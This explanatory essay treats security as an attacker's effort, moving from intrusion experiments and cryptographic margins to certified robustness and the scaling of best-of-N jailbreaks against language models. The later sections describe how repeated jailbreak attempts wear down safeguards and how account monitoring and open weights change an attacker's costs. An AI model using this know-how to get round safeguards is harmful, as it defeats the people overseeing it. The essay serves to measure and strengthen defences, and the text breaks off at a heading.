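| Operating time until the next failure | Attackers' effort until the next breach |

Time had to be dropped as the measure of security because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, however weak it is. Attackers may also do most of their work elsewhere, for instance by practising on a similar system. A bribe takes almost no time whatever its size, but a larger one is more likely to work. A measure of effort could in principle cover all of this, including the attacker's money, working hours and skill.

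If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is the probability that the system survives an effort *e*:

$$R(e) = P(E > e)$$

The simplest assumption is that each hour of attack has the same chance of success, no matter how many hours have already failed. *R*(*e*) is then an exponential curve, exp(−*e*/*m*), where *m* is the mean effort to a breach. Suppose *m* is 1,000 hours. If attackers together spend 50 hours a month on the system (600 hours a year), its chance of surviving the year is exp(−0.6), or 55%. If they spend 500 hours a month, the chance is exp(−6), or 0.25%.

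The system is equally strong in both cases. Littlewood and colleagues therefore separated how breaches depend on effort from how much effort attackers spend over time. They concentrated on the first, which seemed to them closer to a property of the system. But an owner needs to know both to judge whether the system will survive the year.

### What makes effort difficult

The exponential curve may be wrong in either direction. Attackers are likely to try their most promising ideas early, so the chance of success per hour should fall as these run out. But they also learn from their failures, which should raise that chance. Suppose a door has 10,000 possible codes and an attacker never repeats one. The chance that the next guess is right starts at 1 in 10,000, and after 9,000 failures it is 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two tendencies might roughly cancel, but had no data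 to show it. They also saw no reason to assume that unlimited effort always leads to a breach, so *R*(*e*) might level off above zero for some systems.

An attacker who has made 9,000 failed guesses hasn't broken in, but another attacker would pay for the list of those guesses. Littlewood and colleagues therefore wanted to model rewards as well as breaches. Rewards may be money, revenge, curiosity or personal satisfaction, and they determine how much effort an attacker will put in. Getting caught counts as a negative reward, so better detection can protect a system even if it doesn't make a break-in harder. The attacker's gain can also differ from the owner's loss. For example, a thief might ruin a file's owner by selling the file for a small sum.

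Adding up attackers is another problem. If every hour is as good as any other, the chance of surviving *n* attackers who spend efforts *e*₁ to *e*ₙ is

$$R(e_1, \dots, e_n) = \exp\left(-\frac{e_1 + \dots + e_n}{m}\right)$$

It is hard to believe that a thousand people who each try for an hour are exactly as dangerous as one person who tries for a thousand hours, as this formula implies. The thousand may all try the same few ideas, while the one person has time to learn the system and invent something new. Similarly, the fact that an AI model has withstood millions of casual attempts shows little about how it would do against one well-prepared team.

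Probabilities also depend on who estimates them. The attacker chooses the attacks without knowing which will work, and the owner can't predict them even if he knows the system well. Littlewood and colleagues added an all-knowing observer who sees every breach, including those the owner misses. The owner can learn how much he underestimates breaches in general by comparing his own count with this observer's in a test.

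They recommended starting with systems of modest security, because researchers need many breaches to fit a curve and a very secure system provides hardly any. Engineers had already faced this problem with software that must almost never fail, where attempts to prove extreme reliability had been "notably unsuccessful".

### Thirteen students and a network

Members of the group then joined researchers at Chalmers University in Gothenburg to find out whether anyone could measure effort. *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, 1994) presented the pilot experiment, and *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) gave the full account.

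The target was a network of 22 workstations and a file server that other people were using for their normal work. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students with ordinary user accounts. They had to work alone, avoid disrupting the system, and report every attack and breach, including the hours they spent and what they gained. To make them behave like real attackers, the experimenters told them that a points scheme based on real-life rewards would decide who won a prize. The experimenters had not yet devised the scheme. Most of the students they later asked said the points and the prize did not affect their behaviour.

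The briefing attracted 22 students, and 13 took part. In seven weeks they filed 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. About two thirds of the methods were standard ones, which the students generally already knew. Nine students tried the most common method, and all succeeded. Seven of them then gained control of the whole system. Many saw no point in trying anything else after that, and some were disappointed that it had been so easy.

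The system's administrator knew about the experiment and had agreed to behave as usual. He barely noticed the attacks. His only definite response to an attacker was to restore a password that a student had changed. He also shut the system down a few times because of heavy loads, at least some of which came from the attacks. As with a safe that has no alarm, nobody was likely to interrupt an attack on this network, however many hours it took.

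The experiment did not produce a scale of effort, because Olovsson and colleagues found no way to add up different kinds of effort or put a number on skill. Some attacks took a student's working time, while others took hours of computing on several machines or depended on another user doing something. Many used free software that somebody else had spent months writing. Some students also left out the time they spent thinking, and those who worked on several attacks at once could not say how long each had taken. Rewards were no easier to quantify, and because nobody faced punishment, the experiment could not measure how much the fear of detection deters real attackers.

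### What became of the programme

Later experiments gave the exponential curve some support. Erland Jonsson's doctoral thesis, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), and a 1997 paper by Jonsson and Olovsson, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, divide an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then try standard methods, and finally have to invent new ones. Most of the recorded attacks fell in the standard phase, where the times between breaches were consistent with an exponential distribution. This support is limited because the attackers were students using known methods on ordinary networks, and the experiments measured time instead of effort, the variable meant to replace it. The curve does not apply to the innovative phase, where breaches were rarer, but that phase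 matters most for a well-defended system.

*Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security* (Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche) calculates an attacker's effort instead of observing it. It maps the ways one user of a network could acquire another's privileges. Each step has a success rate λ and therefore a mean effort of 1/λ, from which the paper computes the mean effort to reach a sensitive target. If the only route has steps with mean efforts of 10 and 40 hours, the total is 50 hours. The researchers monitored a large real system this way for more than a year.

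The result still depends on what counts as effort. If an attacker can reach the target by either of two single steps, each with a mean of 40 hours, the model adds their rates and gives a mean of 20 hours. That is the right elapsed time if a program runs both attacks in parallel, but a lone attacker who divides the working day between them still needs 40 hours of work on average. Ortalo and colleagues intended their measure mainly to show whether one system was getting better or worse, not to compare different systems. They did not expect to validate it directly, because real attacks are too rare and hired attackers may not behave like real ones.

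Some later models include detection. In *Intrusion process modeling for security quantification*, the attacker needs time for each phase of an intrusion, and the system may detect and interrupt the attack before it finishes. This is closer to a safe that has to resist a burglar until the police arrive, but someone still has to supply the attacker's speeds and the chances of detection.

A more basic objection is that measuring security can change it. Yee (2001), in *Security Metrology and the Monty Hall Problem*, splits the effort of an attack into the hours needed to discover a weakness (*D*), to engineer an attack on it (*E*) and to carry the attack out (*X*). Suppose a team of testers needs 400 hours, 80 hours and one hour, which gives the system a rating of 481 hours. If the team publishes the weakness, the next attacker needs only 81 hours, and anyone who gets hold of the finished tool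 needs one. Even if the team publishes only the rating, attackers learn that a weakness of about that difficulty exists. If the owner repairs the weakness, the rating no longer applies, and nobody knows how many hours the next one will take.

Yee's formula helps explain why ratings work better for safes than for most software. UL's testers start with the drawings and may take the safe apart, so they have largely finished discovery before the clock starts. The minutes on the label measure *X*, the labour of getting through the steel, which every burglar has to repeat for every safe. The British door cylinders had a small *X*, so their certificates lost most of their value once burglars passed the method on. For software, *X* is often close to zero. Well-chosen cryptographic keys are an exception, because an attacker who knows the method still has to search for each key.

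### A named attacker, means, effort and response

Ratings that work in practice specify an attacker, the attacker's means, an amount of effort and a response. Ratings for nuclear plants specify the size of the attacking force instead of effort.

| Rating | Attacker | Means | Effort | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL-30 safe | Two testers who have studied the drawings | Listed hand and power tools | 30 minutes of tool contact | Somebody who arrives before the burglars finish |
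| ASTM forced-entry rating | A spontaneous mob | Hand tools | Minutes | Guards or police |
| Nuclear plant | Trained groups with inside help | Weapons, explosives, vehicles, cyber attack | A force of secret size | Armed guards, with the government responsible for larger threats |
| Littlewood and colleagues' measure | Any stated group of attackers | Anything, including bribery | No agreed unit | None in the basic model |

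For AI models, researchers have started to express the effort of an attack in computing operations, hours and money, but the response to an attack gets less attention. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use the nuclear industry's concept of a "design basis", the worst conditions a system must handle, and argue that safety is a property of the whole system in its environment. Most of the AI safety frameworks they examined relied on red-teaming and adjusting the model, and did not mention independent guards around it. Developers have since added classifiers and account monitoring, so a rating of the model alone would leave out part of the protection.

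The protection a rating represents can depend on how the defender responds to an attack. A model might withstand 100 attempts to make it fulfill a harmful request, but a program that tries once every ten seconds would get through those in about 17 minutes. If the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, the attacker needs five accounts, and the effort depends mainly on how hard it is to open a new one. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), attackers can run it on their own computers, much as a burglar might take a safe home, and nobody monitors what they do there.

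Timing matters even more for dangerous information than for a safe. Police who arrive late may still catch the burglars and recover the money. Once a model has given forbidden help, the developer can close the account to prevent further requests from it, but can't take back the answer.

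## When does a rating hold against the worst possible attack?

A TL-30 label shows that two testers failed to get into a safe within half an hour. Cryptographers want an encryption key's rating to hold against anyone with a stated amount of computing power, including people who know the whole design and think of attacks that no tester tried. Machine-learning researchers have proved similar guarantees for some neural networks, and a few have tried to extend them to language models.

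### What an extra bit costs

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of bits (zeros and ones). An attacker who knows the cipher but not the key can always try every key in turn. There are 2ⁿ keys of *n* bits, and on average the attacker finds the right one halfway through. For a 128-bit key, that takes 2¹²⁷ guesses, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. At 10¹⁸ guesses a second, the search lasts

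$$\frac{2^{127}}{10^{18}\ \text{per second}} \approx 1.7\times 10^{20}\ \text{seconds} \approx 5\times 10^{12}\ \text{years}$$

This is almost 400 times the age of the universe. The chance that the attacker succeeds within a century is about one in 100 billion.

Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys and adds almost no work for the defender. AES, the most widely used cipher, scrambles a message in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. With about 40% more computation, the defender multiplies the attacker's search by 2¹²⁸, a far larger gain in strength than any bridge builder could get from a similar increase in materials.

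Near misses don't help the attacker, because a guess with one wrong bit produces the same kind of gibberish as a guess with 60 wrong bits. Choosing guesses cleverly doesn't help either, because the defender draws the key at random. The figure of one in 100 billion therefore holds whatever order the attacker tries the keys in. The snow calculation doesn't hold against a saboteur in the same way, because its randomness came from the weather, which a saboteur could replace with a deliberate choice.

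### Rounds in reserve

The calculation assumes that no method is much faster than trying every key, which nobody has proved for AES. Cryptographers instead attack weakened versions with fewer rounds. They count a version as broken if an attack takes far less work than trying every key, even if the attack is still impractical. A cipher's security margin is the difference between the number of rounds it uses and the number they have broken. AES-128, which has 128-bit keys, uses ten rounds, and the best attacks reach seven.

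Aumasson's *Too Much Crypto* lists attacks on reduced-round versions of AES by year. Breaking five rounds took 2⁴⁵ steps in 1998 and 2¹⁶ in 2019, which a laptop finishes in a moment. A 2013 attack on seven rounds takes 2⁹⁹ steps and requires the victim to encrypt 2⁹⁷ blocks chosen by the attacker, or about 2.5 quintillion terabytes. Attacks had reached seven rounds by 2000, and on AES-128 they still go no further. Relying on the other three of its ten rounds assumes that this will continue. The evidence for that assumption is that many capable people have tried to break AES for a quarter of a century and published what they found.

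AI models now also search for cryptographic flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one such search by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The model made an attack on seven rounds of AES-128 between 200 and 800 times faster, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). This reduces the attacker's work by eight to ten bits, but the attack still needs an impractical amount of data. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) thinks the model's failure to find a stronger attack may matter more.

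The same project did more damage to HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK-512 was designed for 128 bits of security, so an attack should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Aumasson writes that the new attack lowers this to at most 108 bits, and speculatively to 81. A drop of 20 bits means about a million times fewer steps. Cryptographers have had much less time to attack HAWK than AES, and it is still a candidate in a standards project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so the weakness came to light before the scheme was widely used. *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2020) examines how far public competitions, which many people regard as the safest way to choose a cipher, reduce the risk.

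Cryptographers disagree about how many spare rounds are enough. Aumasson argues that several common ciphers would be just as safe with significantly fewer rounds, and that their margins are inconsistent. ChaCha20 uses 20 rounds, while the best attacks he lists reach seven and would take 2²³⁸ steps. But attacks can advance suddenly. *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Meta used AI models to extend a statistical test of AEGIS-128L from two rounds to four. Meta found no weakness in the full cipher.

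### How RSA keys lost their margin

RSA, a method that has protected web traffic since the 1990s, shows how a rating wears away. An RSA key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can recover the primes from the product can break the key, and this takes far less work than trying all the possibilities. For the best public method, the work for a number *N* grows roughly as

$$\exp\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

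For numbers of around 900 bits, it takes about 25 extra bits to double the work of factoring, whereas a cipher's key needs only one extra bit to double the work of breaking it. RSA keys must therefore be much longer than cipher keys to give the same protection. *New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit RSA key as about as strong as a 74-bit cipher key.

To measure progress, researchers try to factor a public list of challenge numbers. The record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until September 2026, when it fell twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of the company Cognition and Stephen Weis of Anthropic both had help from AI coding agents, which adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips used for AI. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives these figures for the computing involved:

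| Challenge number | Size | Factored | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | 2,700 years on one processor core |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 3, 2026 | 13.5 years on one GPU |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 19, 2026 | 30 years on one GPU |

In November, Lu also factored RSA-270, which has 895 bits. Anyone can check such results by multiplying the factors. Weis (2026), for example, prints the two primes in *RSA-896*.

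The formula implies that breaking a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as breaking RSA-896, or some 900 GPU-years. A cluster of 2,048 GPUs, the most that Weis used at any time, would need a little over five months. This estimate is rough because it leaves out memory and the traffic between chips. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) nevertheless reports Weis's conclusion that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break such keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents made these attacks cheaper still in November. Anyone who still relies on a 1024-bit key should assume that a rich attacker can break it.

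*Is RSA broken?* estimates that breaking a 2048-bit key would take 35 billion times the work of breaking RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years. The September records came from better engineering, not new mathematics, and the formula had long shown that 1024 bits would be the next common size to fall. NIST stopped allowing new signatures with 1024-bit keys after 2013. That rating aged about as well as a rating can, because its users had more than a decade of warning.

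### A rating that may have been wrong from the start

Elliptic-curve cryptography, which also protects much of the internet, may have given its users less notice. A good 256-bit curve is nominally as strong as AES-128, because the best public attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency as explaining that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies see no immediate threat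 to the public and have not published their methods.

They also did not name the cryptography affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that attackers can probably break 256-bit curves, or at least do so with far less work than cryptographers had thought. The NSA told operators to look for these curves in their systems but still accepted a larger curve and RSA as stopgaps. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already required the larger curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. If Valsorda is right, the 128-bit rating was never true, because the weakness existed before anyone found it, as with KataGo's trouble with rings.

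Hurst also explains that, for many such systems, cryptographers can prove that any efficient attack would yield an efficient way to solve a particular mathematical problem. Security against every possible attack then depends on how hard that problem is, which remains an open question. The rating is therefore only as good as the assumption that nobody can solve the problem quickly.

A proof about very large keys may also mean little for the keys people use. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind the new post-quantum standards. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack works better than older ones only for structures far larger than those in the standards. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by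 independent cryptographers, the attack would take vastly more computation at the sizes in use than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

CIRG asks AI companies to report which systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent on each. Failed attacks are the evidence for a security margin, so that evidence is wasted if they go unpublished, and unpublished successes make the margin look bigger than it is. The defender also has to consider future attack methods, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once somebody finds a way. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more.

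### A proof for image classifiers

An attacker can make a neural network that classifies images mistake a panda for a gibbon by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers proposed many defences that were later broken by attacks designed against them, which made defences with a proof attractive.

Randomized smoothing is one of them. The defender makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and lets the network classify them all. The most common answer wins. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each colour value of each pixel. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to the winning class, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the share for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*,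 proved that the winner stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than the certified radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the bell curve back into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. If σ is 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> is 0.99 and *p*<sub>B</sub> is 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.33 and −2.33, and *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

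The defender supplies the randomness, as with an encryption key, so an attacker who changes the picture only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The proof works because the old and new clouds overlap, so most of the copies that voted for A before are still likely to appear. In the worst case, a change of size *d* lowers A's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − *d*/σ) and raises B's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>) + *d*/σ). In the example, a change of size 1 leaves A with at least 63% of the votes and B with at most 37%. At size 1.16, they could be level. No change within the radius can exceed these limits, even if the attacker knows everything about the network and has unlimited computing power.

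The defender has to estimate the shares by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose the defender sets that chance at 0.1% and σ at 0.5. If the model classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as A, the defender can certify a radius of about 1.23. If it classifies all of 100,000 as A, the radius is about 1.9. A hundred times the computation increases the radius by only about half, a much smaller gain than an extra bit in a key provides. More noise would also widen the radius, but it makes pictures harder to recognise.

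On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5. This radius is tiny because a typical input has about 150,000 colour values, each between 0 and 1. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over all of them moves each by about a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. By comparison, turning a ten-by-ten-pixel white patch black is a change of about 17.

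The guarantee covers every change within the radius, including those nobody has thought of, but not larger ones. A sticker, a slight rotation or a different camera angle can easily fall outside it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that can be used to certify regions of other shapes, but the defender still has to choose the shape before knowing what change the attacker will make.

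A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right, only that it stays the same within the certified region. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses certificates to measure the strength of attacks. It starts from a picture that the smoothed network gets wrong and certifies a region around it in which the network keeps giving the same wrong answer. This proof is as valid as one for a correct answer, so a certificate's value as a safety rating depends on the network being right in the first place.

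### Certificates for language models

Text has no colour values to change slightly, so a certificate for a language model needs another measure of distance. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) that an attacker adds to a harmful request. Its erase-and-check method removes up to a set number of tokens from the prompt in every permitted way and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt.

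Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to disguise it. One of the shortened versions that the filter checks is then the original request, which it flags, so the disguise cannot work, however skilfully the attacker chooses the tokens.

The cost depends on where the attacker may put them. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a limit of 20, the number of checks is:

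| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Full protection against scattered tokens is therefore infeasible at this length. The paper says running time is the method's main limitation. It also reports that the method rejects more harmless prompts as the limit rises, because every extra check can raise a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags one text in 1,000 and its errors are independent, 21 checks stop about 2% of harmless prompts and 1,800 checks stop more than 80%. But the shortened versions resemble one another, so the increase should be smaller.

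The guarantee also applies only to requests that the filter would catch without any disguise. If an attacker rewords a request or asks in another language, the proof does not cover the result, because it is a new request rather than the old one with tokens added. The certified region for images is small but includes changes in every direction, whereas the region for language excludes some of the most natural ways to vary a request.

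### Why rarer is not safe enough

A theorem points the other way and sets a limit on what training can achieve. Wolf and Avnery (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if training makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. Their framework treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well:

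$$P = \alpha P_{\text{bad}} + (1-\alpha) P_{\text{good}}$$

Here α is the weight of the bad source, which may be tiny. When the model reads a prompt that looks like the bad source's writing, it becomes more likely to continue in the same way. If each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad source by e<sup>β</sup> on average, then after *n* sentences the odds are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, e^{\beta n}$$

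Suppose α is one in a million and β is 1. The attacker then needs about 19 sentences to give the bad source a weight of 99%. If further training cuts α to one in a trillion, the attacker needs about 33. Making the behaviour a million times rarer therefore adds only 14 sentences to the attacker's work. This is the reverse of encryption, where a little work by the defender creates an enormous amount for the attacker.

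The result depends on several assumptions. The model must behave like such a mixture, with a weight α above zero. The two sources must remain distinguishable enough that each further sentence shifts the odds by at least some minimum amount. The attacker must be free to write a long enough prompt, and nothing outside the model may intervene. Real models may not meet all of these assumptions. A model may stop shifting after a few sentences, and a classifier that reads the conversation may flag 19 villainous sentences. The theorem also only proves that a suitable prompt exists. Finding it could in principle be as hard as finding a key, although everyday jailbreaks, which Wolf and Avnery cite as a demonstration, suggest that it often isn't.

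The assumption that α stays above zero is fairly realistic for a common kind of training, reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), which examines how good any training method could be for a given model and reward, lists it among the main approaches. In the ideal outcome of such training, an answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward. If the reward is finite, the multiplier can be tiny but never zero, so any answer the original model could give remains possible.

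### What the attacker must not be able to choose

A worst-case rating needs a complete description of what the attacker may do. For exhaustive key search, this is the list of 2¹²⁸ possible keys. For a smoothed image classifier, it is every change to a picture up to a certain size, and the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes. Nobody has such a description for the ways of asking a language model for help, since two requests can mean the same thing without sharing a word.

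Failure must also have an exact definition. It is clear whether a key opens a message or a classifier's answer changes, but experts may disagree about whether a model's answer gives real help with a weapon. A proof about a filter's output applies to harm only if the filter identifies harm correctly.

The rating then needs proof or evidence that every permitted attack fails. Smoothing has a theorem, and AES has decades of public attacks that have got no further than seven rounds. Language models have neither. Developers replace them every few months, so a new model has seldom faced attacks for long, and the lessons from its predecessor may not apply.

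Engineers also need to be able to raise a rating as attackers improve. Someone worried about faster computers can choose a longer encryption key, but no known setting on a language model makes every attack a billion times harder for 40% more computation. Some components around a model can offer stronger guarantees. If a separate program allows an AI agent to send payments only to ten approved accounts, no prompt can make the agent pay an eleventh, provided the program has no bugs and the agent cannot change the list. The engineer can define the failure exactly and check the program against every possible request without knowing what the model will do.

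## How fast does a model's resistance give way as attempts add up?

Since nobody can prove that a language model resists every attack, researchers attack it and count their successes. The success rate depends heavily on how many attempts they allow, so a rate quoted without that number doesn't show how strong the model is. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models, on 159 harmful requests. When they made each request once in plain words, the model gave harmful help with 0.6% of them. An automated attack succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. Part of the rise from 0.6% to 41% came from the attack itself rather than from repetition, but the rise from 41% to 78% came from repetition alone.

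In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that comparing jailbreak methods given different numbers of attempts is like comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. No medical journal would accept that, but they find similar mismatches in well-known work on jailbreaks. One attack method originally got a single answer per request and another got up to 25, so an experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) limits both to five.

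The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as attempts add up. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried two methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The method that was less successful on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

### Some requests fall at once

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. But the chance of success may be much lower for some requests than for others. Feng and colleagues describe this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 that has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β).

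Suppose the chance of success per attempt follows a Beta(0.5, 49.5) distribution. The mean is still 1%, but half of the requests have a chance below 0.46%, and 8% of them have a chance below one in 10,000. At the other end, one request in ten has a chance above 2.7%. The share of requests that survive *N* attempts is

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{49.25}{49.25+N}}$$

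Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The square root is a close approximation for these two parameters. The table compares the results with a fixed chance of 1%.

| Attempts per request | Requests broken if each has a 1% chance | Requests broken if the chances vary around 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 78% |
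| 10,000 | practically 100% | 93% |

The curve flattens because the easiest requests are broken first. Among requests that have survived 100 attempts, the average chance that the next attempt succeeds is 0.5/150, or 0.33%. After 1,000 failed attempts, it is about 0.05%. Each request is as hard to break as it was at the start, but the ones that remain were the hardest, so the average chance of success falls even if the attacker never runs out of new ideas.

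For a given average success rate per attempt, variation among requests helps the defender in the long run. This helps less if the requests that succeed most easily are also the dangerous ones. An attacker usually wants one particular answer, and the average over a list of requests is a poor predictor of how many attempts that answer will take.

### The power law and where it comes from

Hughes and colleagues attacked eight text models up to 10,000 times per request and got past the safeguards on at least half of the requests for each. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are history, but the shape of the curves is still useful. For most of the models, the success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law:

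$$-\ln(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

Attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 41% of the requests with 100 attempts and 78% with 10,000, which implies that the exponent *b* is about 0.28. At that value, making ten times as many attempts divides the negative logarithm of the success rate by about 1.9. If the power law continued to hold, 100,000 attempts would succeed on about 88% of the requests.

This was puzzling because, if each attempt on a single request has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the probability that all *N* fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that this probability did fall exponentially for every individual request, and that the power law appeared only in the average across requests. They proved that, under mild conditions, the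 average follows a power law with exponent *b* exactly when the number of requests with a very small *p* varies as *p* to the power *b* − 1. For a Beta distribution, *b* is α. A few requests with very small *p* therefore determine the curve at large *N*.

Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception, as the success rate against it rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack had broken every request within the permitted attempts, so there was no group of requests that were much harder to break and would have slowed the rise.

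Luck plays a large part in these successes. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it drew a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. The curve also depends on the attack as much as on the model. The team needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 274 after combining their method with another one. A developer who rated the model by the first curve would have overestimated the attempts needed by a factor of 22.

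### Predicting many attempts from a few

Testing thousands of requests thousands of times is expensive, so researchers try to extrapolate. The obvious method is to estimate each request's chance of success per attempt from a small test, then calculate the success rate over more attempts. This gives too low a rate because it assigns zero chance to any request that never succeeded in the test. In the Beta example, 57% of requests fail on all of the first 100 attempts, so the method would predict a success rate of 43% at 1,000 attempts, but the true rate is 78%.

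Feng and colleagues instead estimate the whole distribution, including the part too close to zero to measure directly. If *n* attempts per request have given a success rate ASR(*n*), they predict

$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \bigl(1-\text{ASR}(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

They tested this with three attack methods, two models and two automated judges, using the same 159 requests as Hughes and colleagues. They used the results of 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average and 6 at worst, while the obvious method was off by 12 on average. They also predicted how many attempts an attack would need to succeed on 95% of the requests. They predicted 466 in one case, where the true number was 484, and 382 in another, where the attack needed only 320. The second error would have made the model look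 more resistant than it was.

A developer may also want to know about the worst prompt among a very large number of different ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability *p* that each prompt would produce a particular harmful output, and converted it to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The highest score among *n* prompts tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of *n*. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a test of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then used it to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast probability for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

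A factor of ten is a large difference, enough to separate a failure probability of 0.13% from one of 1.3% in the footbridge calculation. Most of these forecasts also estimated the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways to give the same help.

Hughes et al. and Feng et al. each checked their forecasts over a tenfold increase in attempts, and Jones et al. checked theirs over up to about a thousandfold increase in prompts. Like the snow engineers, Jones et al. assume that the future will resemble the past. Their forecasts require that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test and that attackers don't adapt. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. A new kind of attack can make the old curve useless for prediction, as with KataGo.

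The far end of the curve also depends on the assumption that every request has some chance of succeeding. A Beta distribution builds this in, so every request eventually succeeds if it is repeated enough times. If a model were immune to 10% of requests, the curve would level off at 90%. No finite test can confirm which is true, because even 100 failed attempts in a row show only that the chance of success per attempt is below 3%, with 95% confidence, and the request could still succeed within the next few dozen attempts.

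### What the newest models score

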